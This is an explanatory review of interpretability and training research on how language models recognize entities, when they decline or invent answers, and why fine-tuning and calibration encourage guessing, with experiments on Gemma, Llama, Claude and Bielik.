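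A second test avoids this problem. The researchers edited the model's weights so that no layer could add anything along the unknown direction. In the two-number example, suppose a layer would normally add (5, 0) to the hidden state. That update contains 3 units of the direction (0.6, 0.8), and removing them leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to the direction. After this edit, Gemma 2 2B declined far fewer questions about unknown entities.

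Editing the weights is stronger evidence than steering that the model normally uses the direction, because it removes existing activity instead of forcing an extreme value. However, the researchers tested random directions only for steering, using ten from the same autoencoder at the same layer and strength. Without a similar control for the edited weights, it is harder to tell how much of the drop in refusals came from removing this particular direction.

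The effects were weaker in the other two models. Llama 3.1 8B already declined most questions about unknown entities, so the researchers also tested it on known ones. Adding the unknown direction increased refusals, and removing it from the weights reduced them, but adding the known direction did not. In all three models, it was easier to produce refusals with the unknown direction than to prevent them with the known one.

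### From the base model to the assistant

Ferrando and colleagues found these directions with autoencoders trained on the base models, but the directions also changed refusals in the chat models. Nobody had yet trained the base models to decline questions about unfamiliar people.

Models probably learn to recognize entities because doing so helps them predict text. The best prediction of a player's birthplace is a particular city if the player is famous, but a broad spread of plausible cities if the name is unknown. Pretraining can therefore produce a recognition signal without anyone intending it. Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training examples that encourage the model to refuse rather than invent facts, and such examples could have connected the existing signal to refusal.

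This would also explain why some models, such as Bielik-11B, never decline to answer even though their hidden states distinguish real names from fabricated ones. In these models, that distinction may not be connected to refusal.

The experiment doesn't show directly that post-training created the connection. Base models are trained on plenty of text in which people say they don't know something, so pretraining might already have created it. Steering the base model the same way and counting its refusals would help distinguish these explanations.

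### Effects on recall

The same directions also affect how the model retrieves facts. Each layer's attention consists of several *heads*, which carry information between tokens separately. When Gemma 2 processes a question, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads copy attributes from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. One such head makes "Clippers" and "Raptors" more probable for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, who played for both teams, and "Jamaican" and "reggae" more probable for the song "Boombastic".

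These later heads gave more attention to known entities than to unknown ones. This is consistent with Yuksekgonul and colleagues' finding that a model's attention to an entity's name is linked to the accuracy of its answers. To test for a causal link, Ferrando and colleagues steered the last token of the name and measured the later heads' attention to it. Adding the unknown direction reduced this attention even when the entity was known, and adding the known direction increased it.

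For each model, the researchers compared the effect with that of ten random directions, using 100 prompts. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the chosen direction had a significantly larger effect in the expected way:

| Model | Known direction raised attention | Unknown direction lowered attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
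| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the unknown direction in Gemma 2 9B. That model's second-best unknown direction did better, with significant results in 9 of 10 comparisons, so the signal may be spread over several directions in larger models.

The unknown direction could therefore promote refusal directly, or it could reduce attention to the name, leaving the model with no facts to answer with. The refusal test doesn't distinguish between these because the researchers steered both the name and the markers after the question. An effect on attention would also help explain why the model invented a birthday for Wilson Brown. If the known direction makes later heads read from a name that carries no facts, those heads can supply only details typical of athletes.

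Later work on removing knowledge from models also supports a link to recall. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, identified known and unknown directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They then retrained the models so that a chosen person's name, such as Stephen King's, activated the unknown directions instead of the known ones. The models recalled fewer facts about that person but kept most of their other knowledge.

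### Asking whether a model knows an entity

A recognition signal that affects refusals might also affect a model's answers about its own knowledge. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a particular player, film, song or city, and told it to answer yes or no. They compared the *logits* of the two words, the scores a model converts into probabilities. If the logit for "yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "no", "yes" is about 7.4 times as probable.

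The model favored "yes" for both known and unknown entities. Adding the unknown direction to prompts about known entities made "yes" less probable, and adding the known direction to prompts about unknown entities made it slightly more probable. Recognition therefore somewhat affects the model's reply, but not enough to overcome its tendency to say yes.

This may be one reason models report too much confidence about obscure entities even when their hidden states differ between obscure and famous ones. The question's wording may also have contributed, since the researchers asked only whether the model knew each entity. If they had also asked whether the entity was unfamiliar, they could have separated a tendency to claim knowledge from a tendency to agree with the question.

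### Refusal as the default in Claude

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. The researchers identified *features*, which are interpretable components of the model's activity, much like the directions in a sparse autoencoder. They traced how features affect one another as the model produces an answer, and they call a group of connected features a *circuit*.

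In this account, Claude declines by default because a "can't answer" feature is active for any question and leads the model to reply that it lacks the information. When a question concerns someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities become active and inhibit that feature, so the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin does not activate the features for known entities, so Claude declines.

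The researchers then altered the features while Claude processed the question about Batkin. When they activated the "known answer" features, or inhibited either the "unknown name" or the "can't answer" features, Claude claimed that Batkin played chess. Anthropic says this happened "quite consistently" but gives no rate.

Anthropic illustrates the circuit with these two names and doesn't report how many other prompts it tested. The method captures only part of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and can introduce artifacts. Tracing a circuit for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work, which makes it hard to test many entities. The interventions are good evidence that the features matter for Batkin, but they don't show how often the same circuit determines whether Claude answers.

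Refusal could also work the other way round, with the model answering by default and declining only when something marks the entity as unknown. The two arrangements give the same result for most names:

| Signal from the name | Declining is the default | Answering is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Answers | Answers |
| Unknown | Declines | Declines |
| Neither | Declines | Answers |

Names that produce neither signal may be common. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the new songs activated neither of the two chosen directions.

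The Gemma results fit somewhat better with the idea that the model answers by default, because removing the unknown direction greatly reduced refusals. If refusal only required the absence of a known signal, removing that direction should have had little effect. But inhibiting the "unknown name" features also made Claude answer, so a positive signal for unknown names seems to contribute to refusal in Claude too. The main difference may be how strongly each developer trained its model to decline when the signals are weak.

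Because the model declines by default, an error in recognition can lead it to invent an answer. If the known-entity features activate for a familiar name when the model lacks the fact requested, they can suppress a refusal that would have been correct.

### Steering refusals in Gemma 4

Brzezinka tested a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, with questions in Polish about 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 fabricated athletes. He found a familiarity direction without an autoencoder, by subtracting the average hidden state for obscure and fabricated athletes from the average for well-known ones. He then added this direction at layer 30, at every position in the text, at 13 different strengths.

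Pushing the model toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it toward "familiar" lowered refusals about unknown athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Refusals rose or fell steadily as the push grew stronger. The results also held with five sampled answers to each question, with refusal rates of about 98% and 2% at the two extremes.

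Brzezinka produced these effects with much weaker steering than Ferrando and colleagues used. Based on the formula he gives, the added vector was about 39% as long as the hidden state when it produced 100% refusals, and about 13% as long when it eliminated them. The altered states were therefore probably closer to ordinary ones, although he steered at every position, including while the model was writing its answer.

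The random controls are less informative. Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal in Polish, but they made between 39% and 100% of the outputs incoherent, including all of them at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect. Incoherent outputs can't show whether a more ordinary change to the hidden state would have caused a refusal. A direction with an unrelated meaning, such as one that separates athletes from musicians, might be a better control because it could change the model's activity without making its output incoherent.

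Brzezinka also looked for a direction that represents refusal. At layer 44, near the end of the model, he compared questions about unfamiliar athletes that the model refused to answer with those it answered. Pushing the model away from refusal along this direction lowered the refusal rate for unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%. Pushing it toward refusal raised the rate by only 5 to 7 percentage points. The already high rate may explain the small increase, but pushing toward refusal also had no effect on questions about well-known athletes.

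The refusal direction is largely separate from the familiarity direction. Their *cosine similarity* was −0.14, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite, so the familiarity direction is not simply the refusal direction reversed. This addresses a weakness in the confidence experiment on Gemma 3 27B, where the direction may partly have represented the choice to decline.

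A familiarity score predicted the model's refusals much better among well-known athletes (AUROC 0.955) than among unfamiliar ones (about 0.6). For the unfamiliar athletes, hidden states in the late layers predicted refusals almost perfectly. Yet steering along the familiarity direction controlled refusals in both groups. This may be because the unfamiliar athletes all had similarly low familiarity, so the small differences between them mattered less than other features of the question, whereas steering moves familiarity much further than it varies within that group.

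The main results cover only athletes and one model. Brzezinka also measured the effect of steering on the same athletes he had used to find the directions, which could exaggerate the effect. A separate check suggests that the familiarity direction is not specific to those athletes. When he recalculated it from some of them, it separated the rest into known and unknown with an AUROC of 0.800, compared with 0.802 for the athletes used in the calculation.

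He cautions that strong steering doesn't prove that the model ordinarily decides this way, since adding a direction at every position can change refusals even if the model normally decides in another way. He suggests steering only the last token of the question, before the model begins its answer, and testing on athletes not used to find the direction. Another option is to transfer only the natural level of familiarity from a question about a well-known athlete to one about an unknown athlete. If the model normally relies on this signal, the transfer should remove much of the difference in refusals between the two questions.

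## What happens when the name is familiar but the fact is not known?

When a model recognizes a name but lacks the fact asked for, it is likely to answer anyway, and its internal activity gives a weaker warning than it does for an unfamiliar name. Familiarity with an entity and knowledge of a fact about it can vary separately, which gives four cases:

| | Fact known | Fact not known |
|---|---|---|
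| Familiar name | Which sport does Michael Jordan play? Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball". | Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher. Claude 3.5 Haiku names a famous paper he did not write. |
| Unfamiliar name | In what city was Zijah Sokolović born? GPT-3 answers "Sarajevo". | How high is Mount Silverhorn, an invented mountain? A model predicts a specific height. |

The Sokolović example is the least certain. Nobody measured whether his name was familiar to GPT-3, and a model could guess the largest city in Bosnia from a Bosnian name.

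*Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares matched real and fictional names. The model was almost equally uncertain about the heights of the fictional Mount Silverhorn (entropy 2.36) and the real Mount Cook (2.14). But when the researchers translated its internal activity into tokens, they found specific facts for real entities and only fragments of the name for fictional ones.

If a model answered whenever the name was familiar and declined otherwise, it would handle questions about Jordan and Mount Silverhorn correctly. But it would decline a question about Sokolović that it could answer, and it would guess when asked for a paper by Karpathy.

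### Where recognition helps least

KEEN, like any signal that depends only on the entity, gives every question about Napoleon the same score, so it can't show which of those questions a model can answer correctly. The lives of famous people include many obscure details, and a model may get only some of them right.

A model can also confuse an obscure person with a famous one of the same name. In the question "Where did Michael Jordan, the dentist from Leeds, study?", the hidden state at "Jordan" can't reflect the word "dentist", because the model attends only to earlier tokens. That state is the same as in a question about the basketball player that begins with the same words. The model can correct the confusion at later tokens, but a probe that reads only the name would miss the correction. Putting "the Leeds dentist" before the name would at least make the clue available by the time the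 model reaches it.

The closest evidence on shared names concerns a misspelling. Ferrando and colleagues show that their "known" direction is active on "Michael Jordan" and their "unknown" direction is active on "Michael Joordan". One extra letter can therefore change which direction is active, but this doesn't show what happens when two people's names are spelled identically.

The language of a question can also affect whether a model recalls a fact. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering the model's entity-recognition features still worked on this wrong answer.

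### A familiar name that suppresses a refusal

The Karpathy example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the study behind Anthropic's account of refusal as Claude's default. When asked to name one paper by Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

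For the question about Batson, features for unknown names helped activate the "can't answer" features, and none of the known-answer features the researchers had identified were active. For the question about Karpathy, several features for known entities and known answers were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. They inhibited the features that would have led to a refusal. Claude then guessed a title that suited a deep learning researcher.

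The researchers tested this explanation by inhibiting the known-entity and known-answer features in the Karpathy question. The "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough inhibition Claude declined to answer. Conversely, activating the known-answer features in the Batson question made Claude invent an answer.

These interventions are good evidence that recognizing Karpathy's name contributed to the error, but weaker evidence that it was the whole cause, because the researchers needed changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was also not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism, and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

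The example suggests that a model with this circuit may be especially likely to make errors about moderately well-known people, because their names may be familiar enough to suppress a refusal even though the model knows few facts about them. It doesn't show how often such errors happen, or whether Claude had stored the title of a paper Karpathy did write and failed to recall it, as Calderon and colleagues found for many facts in other models.

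### Errors that resemble recall

A wrong answer about a familiar person may come from a real association. A model that links Barack Obama with Chicago can correctly answer that he worked there, but the same link could lead it to answer wrongly that he was born there. Cheang, Chan and colleagues use a similar example in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* to argue that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and is a much weaker sign of whether the answer is true.

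They asked the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about people, covering their fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. For each answer, they blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure was the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the original probabilities *P* and the new ones *Q*:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

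In an invented example, blocking Obama's name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.80 to 0.10. With all other continuations grouped together, the divergence is about 0.28. Blocking an unknown person's name lowers the probability of "Portland" only from 0.10 to 0.08, a divergence of about 0.0006, so the answer barely depended on the person.

The researchers called a wrong answer *associated* if its divergence exceeded the average for right answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from right answers in Llama, measured by AUROC:

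| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well but associated errors poorly. Results for Mistral were similar, with the probe at the end of the prompt reaching an AUROC of 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated errors.

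The researchers' definitions of the two groups exaggerate this contrast. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than the average right answer does, so a detector that looks for weak dependence on the name will miss these errors almost by definition. The researchers acknowledge this problem for attention, but they also found that altering hidden states at the name and at the end of the prompt affected associated errors and right answers in similar ways. An AUROC of 0.69 also indicates some information about truth, though not enough for a reliable warning.

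The same overlap made refusal hard to teach. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors while keeping its right answers. On new questions, it declined 82% of those with unassociated errors but only 28% of those with associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of such questions.

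These results are less discouraging for obscure entities than for famous ones, because associated errors are rare among the least-viewed people. Most errors about these people are of the kind that internal signals can detect. But the study covers only four kinds of fact about people, and associations may cause more errors about films or places.

### Recognizing athletes without knowing the facts

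Brzezinka (2026) found an even clearer gap between familiarity and factual accuracy in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, which preceded his comparison of twelve models. He tested four sizes of Bielik, the Polish model family, on athletes, writers, musicians and cities, with 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 fabricated entities of each type. A probe at the end of the question separated the well-known entities from the fabricated ones almost perfectly for every type and model size. It separated well-known athletes from real but obscure ones equally well, so odd spellings in the invented names don't explain the result.

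Brzezinka also tried a signal that needs no training. His idea was that recall might concentrate a model's activity in fewer neurons than guessing does. If neuron *i* has activation *a*<sub>i</sub>, the *inverse participation ratio* is

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

Four equally active neurons have an IPR of 0.25, while activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.58. Either IPR or a related entropy-based measure, whichever did better, separated well-known from fabricated athletes with an AUROC of 0.95–0.98. Brzezinka counted separation in either direction, so these scores alone don't confirm that activity is more concentrated during recall.

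He then graded five answers about each well-known athlete. An athlete counted as right if all five answers got the key facts right and invented no major achievement. The small models often identified the person correctly but added false details, such as a world championship title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The table compares the two abilities:

| Bielik model | Probe: well-known or fabricated | Well-known athletes right | Probe: right or wrong, well-known athletes only |
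|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 6 of 42 | 0.68 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 16 of 42 | 0.76 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 24 of 42 | 0.71 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 33 of 42 | 0.93 |

The smallest model recognized the well-known athletes about as well as the largest did, but it described far fewer of them correctly. Familiarity with a name can evidently develop long before reliable knowledge of the facts.

The last column is unreliable because Brzezinka reports the best result from any layer, which can be high by chance with only 42 athletes. When he shuffled the labels once as a check, the best layer scored 0.81 for the 1.5B model and 0.82 for the 7B model, higher than their real results. The largest model's 0.93 depends on only nine athletes it got wrong. Brzezinka therefore treats the results as failing to demonstrate a signal for factual accuracy, though they don't rule one out.

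He also concludes that semantic entropy, the disagreement in meaning among sampled answers, detects errors better, with an AUROC of 0.87 for the largest model. But that figure covers all 126 athletes, including the 84 obscure and fabricated ones. It is also apparently based on a stricter standard, under which answers about only 19 athletes, all well known, counted as correct. A score that only separated the 42 well-known athletes from the other 84 would have an AUROC of about 0.89, so semantic entropy may be detecting unfamiliar names here too.

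The familiarity scores were near-perfect partly because the athletes chosen were very famous. A similar probe did less well in his later study, which used a broader set of names.

### A direction that predicts errors

Ferrando and colleagues found a separate signal that may be more closely tied to the missing fact. They took their known and unknown directions from the end of the entity's name, but read this signal from the hidden state just before the model's reply, which can also reflect the content of the question.

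They used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model than those in their steering experiments, and removed every question it declined to answer. They then looked for a sparse-autoencoder direction whose activity differed between right and wrong answers. They scored each direction with the *t*-statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, and again ranked directions by their lowest score across entity types.

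On new questions, the best direction separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation or a patient whose condition the authorities did not disclose. Gemma therefore seems to represent something like "this is unknown" before some of its wrong answers, but still gives them.

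This result is in tension with the claim that internal states contain little information about truth, but it doesn't refute it. The test mixes more and less familiar films, songs and cities, so the direction's score of 0.73 could come partly from detecting unfamiliar entities. The test also leaves out basketball players, because Gemma declined nearly all questions about them. A stricter test would compare right and wrong answers about the *same* entity, such as a film for which the model names the right director but the wrong screenwriter. Familiarity with the film couldn't explain a difference between those two answers.

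### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Other researchers argue that models encode more about the truth of their answers than their replies reveal. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that the signal of whether an answer is correct is strongest at the tokens that contain the answer. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", those are the tokens for "Hartford". A probe at the end of the sentence can miss much of the signal.

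On TriviaQA questions, a probe at the end of the question predicted whether Mistral 7B's chat version would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.76. At the answer tokens, the AUROC rose to 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method based on token probabilities. For Llama 3 8B's chat version, the three figures were 0.77, 0.83 and 0.79. Familiarity with the entity can explain why the probe works before the answer, but it doesn't easily explain the improvement afterward. The hidden states at the answer seem to contain some information about whether that answer fits the question.

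These results are compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones. If the errors occur in the same proportions as in Llama, its overall AUROC is 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69, or 0.89. A detector can therefore look accurate on a mixed set of questions while missing many errors about familiar subjects. Orgad and colleagues also found that their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, so the probes do not detect truthfulness in general.

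A probe might also find a right answer that the model fails to give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks right answers above wrong ones. For a question *q* and a scoring method *S*, it is the share of pairs of a right answer *a* and a wrong answer *ã* that the method ranks correctly:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\bigr]$$

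Here Ω is the set of all such pairs. If a method gives the right answer a score of 0.6 and three wrong answers scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, it ranks two of the three pairs correctly, so *K* is 0.67. A model has *hidden knowledge* if a method that uses its internal activity gets a higher *K* than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

The researchers tested three chat models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was missing. On average, a probe scored 40% higher for knowledge than the output probabilities did. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though it was not among the model's sampled answers.

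Part of the gap may come from training, because the researchers fitted the probe to answers from about 2,000 other questions, while the methods based on output probabilities had no such training. The probe could have learned what plausible spouses or record labels look like. But that alone would not let it rank one right name above many plausible wrong ones that the model had generated.

Calderon and colleagues found that models fail to recall stored facts more often when the subject is less popular, so drawing on hidden knowledge might improve answers about obscure entities. The gains so far are modest. Using the probe to choose among sampled answers raised accuracy by 12% relative to the model's usual answer. For most questions where none of the sampled answers was right, the probe also failed to rank the right answer first. The averages in Gekhman and colleagues combine all subjects, so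 they don't show how the results vary with popularity.

Ranking answers is also a different task from recognizing that the model has no answer. One candidate will rank first even when the question is about a fabricated person. To decline such a question, a program would need to detect that the top score was too low, and a program that ranks answers well can't necessarily do that.

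## Why does training leave models willing to guess?

Each stage of training can encourage guessing in a different way. Pretraining leads a model to produce false statements about rarely mentioned facts, though it doesn't by itself make the model overconfident about them. Fine-tuning on example answers can teach the model to guess when it lacks a fact. Preference training and the usual way of grading tests favor assertive answers on any subject.

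In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

### Facts that appear once in training

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue that a good text predictor will produce some false statements even if its training text contains no errors. Their argument concerns *arbitrary* facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from anything else it has learned. The answer to a sum isn't arbitrary, because it follows from rules.

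Suppose a training text states birthdays 20 times. Nine of the statements give Albert Einstein's, five give Marie Curie's, two give a local politician's, and the other four give the birthdays of four other people, once each. We can estimate how often new text will state a birthday missing from the training text by removing one of the 20 statements at random and treating it as new. Its birthday is missing from the remaining 19 only if it was one of the four that appear once, so the chance is 4/20, or 20%. This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which uses the share of observations seen exactly once to approximate the chance that the next observation will be something unseen.

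A model that predicts text well has to give some probability to these unseen birthdays. If it produced only birthdays from its training text, it would give them 100% of its probability, although they make up only about 80% of the birthdays in new text. Kalai and Vempala would call such a model miscalibrated because they compare the probability a model gives to statements with how often those statements occur in real text, not with how often its answers are right.

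A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to birthdays that were not in its training data. It has no information about which one of the 365 possible dates is correct for each person, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to cover questions and "I don't know" responses. In their version, with a probability of at least 99%,

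$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples and δ is the miscalibration. If *s* is 20%, *E* is 364, *N* is 100 million and the model is perfectly calibrated, the error rate is at least 18%. The original version subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. With one true date for every 364 false ones, that term is 0.82, so the original bound gives no useful minimum for birthdays. It was better suited to statements with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and when.

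This 18% is a share of all answers about birthdays, most of which concern famous people. The errors fall on people whose birthdays the model never saw, so the bound predicts a much higher error rate for obscure people than for famous ones. The bound doesn't imply that the model is wrong about birthdays it saw once, which are used only to estimate how many it never saw.

### How far the argument reaches

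The proof assumes that the training text is true and that each document contains at most one fact. These simplifications matter little, because errors in the text would only add to a model's mistakes. Kalai and Vempala also assume that no statement the model hasn't seen is much more likely than other unseen statements to be true or to appear in text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the assumption about how likely statements are to appear, the bound weakens as the training text grows and eventually becomes uninformative.

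Real questions often violate these assumptions. A Bosnian name makes some birthplaces more likely than others, so "Sarajevo" is a much better guess for Zijah Sokolović's birthplace than any date is for his birthday. The bound is therefore weaker for birthplaces, which are only partly arbitrary.

Calibration itself is a more plausible assumption for base models. Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to a group of statements that make up only 80% of real text. Lowering the whole group's probability would improve the model's predictions, so pretraining should already have made that change. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports more than 650 tests of a related property, whether the probability a model gives to an answer's meaning matches how often that answer is right. Base models were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. But a model can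 be well calibrated on average and overconfident about obscure entities.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the bound experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They found that effect sizes varied considerably with the model and the data, so they claim only a qualitative relationship between false statements, facts seen only once, and miscalibration.

The bound is also only a minimum. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make errors about facts that appear several times, such as the titles of published papers. Yet Claude 3.5 Haiku named the wrong paper for Andrej Karpathy, and BLOOM-176B answered most questions incorrectly when its training text contained about ten relevant documents. Such errors must come from limited capacity or failed recall.

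The argument also does not explain why models are so confident when they are wrong. A calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday would give each date a probability of about 0.3%. If made to answer, it would name a date with low probability, and probably a different one each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did. The wrong answers in Ni and colleagues' study had far higher probabilities.

Kalai and colleagues argue that only calibrated base models will inevitably make things up, though some writers have concluded that all language models will. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. It would predict ordinary text badly, but an assistant doesn't need to do that. Later training could therefore remove the guesses, though it would make the model less calibrated.

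### Example answers that the model could not have known

The first step after pretraining is usually *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce sample answers. Some of those answers contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns from such answers in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*.

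They call a question unfamiliar if the base model tends to get it wrong, so their measure concerns the missing fact and not the name. Their hypothesis is that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but can reduce its training loss by learning what such answers look like in general. The best single guess is the distribution of answers *P* with the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar examples:

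$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the sample answer to question *i* and 𝓛 is the loss. If half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions have the answer B and half have C, the best guess gives B and C a 50% probability each, whatever the question asks.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For both copies, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. The right answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly for the first copy, but were split between B and C for the second. Both copies favored the right letter on new questions that were familiar. As questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

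They then fine-tuned three models on TriviaQA questions:

| Answers used in fine-tuning | Response as questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The right answer to every question | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | More "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | No change in how often it declined |

The random version shows that a model learns when to decline only if the phrase accompanies questions the model can't answer, not just from seeing the phrase often. If training instead pairs unfamiliar questions with specific right answers, the model learns to produce something specific. This predicts more guessing on obscure subjects and little change on familiar ones. But the evidence comes from one small model, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers completely unfamiliar questions better than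 partly familiar ones.

### Damage to facts the model already had

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that learning new facts can also make a model get questions wrong that it previously answered correctly. They used a base version of Google's PaLM 2 and questions built from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organization. To see how well the model knew each fact, they gave it ten prompts with different examples and collected its most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt.

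A fact counted as *highly known* if the model's most probable answer was right with all ten prompts, and *maybe known* if it was right with only some of them. It counted as *weakly known* if a right answer appeared only among the random samples, and *unknown* if none of the 170 answers was right. Unknown facts made up 36% of the data.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on each kind of fact separately. The table gives accuracy on new questions, first when they stopped training at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and then after 50 passes:

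| Facts used in fine-tuning | All questions | Questions on highly known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping training early avoided most of the harm. With longer training, accuracy on the facts it had known best fell by 40 percentage points. The study didn't sort facts by popularity, but the best-known facts are probably mostly about well-covered entities, so this damage affects those entities as well as obscure ones.

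In other runs, the researchers mixed known and unknown facts in different proportions. A simple regression described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the share of the training set that is known facts the model has learned, and *u* is the share that is unknown facts it has learned. If half the training facts are known and half are unknown, a model that has learned only the known ones would score about 40.6%, and one that has learned them all would score about 36.4%. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from fine-tuning. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming the founders of organizations.

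Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to give answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. But they measured accuracy, which would fall whether the model had started guessing or had forgotten facts. One result supports the guessing explanation. When the researchers replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", longer training didn't lower accuracy on the questions the model still answered.

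*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another possible mechanism, in which learning a new fact makes its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that learns a fact whose answer is a city might then name that city as the birthplace of people with no connection to it.

Fifty passes is an extreme amount of fine-tuning, and developers can avoid the problem by choosing their examples carefully. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta did this for Llama 3 by selecting examples that matched what the model had learned in pretraining. This cause may therefore matter less in newer models.

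### Preference training and calibration

In the next stage, people or other models compare pairs of responses, and developers train the model to produce responses like the preferred ones. Often they first train a *reward model* to predict these preferences, then use reinforcement learning to increase the reward the assistant's responses receive.

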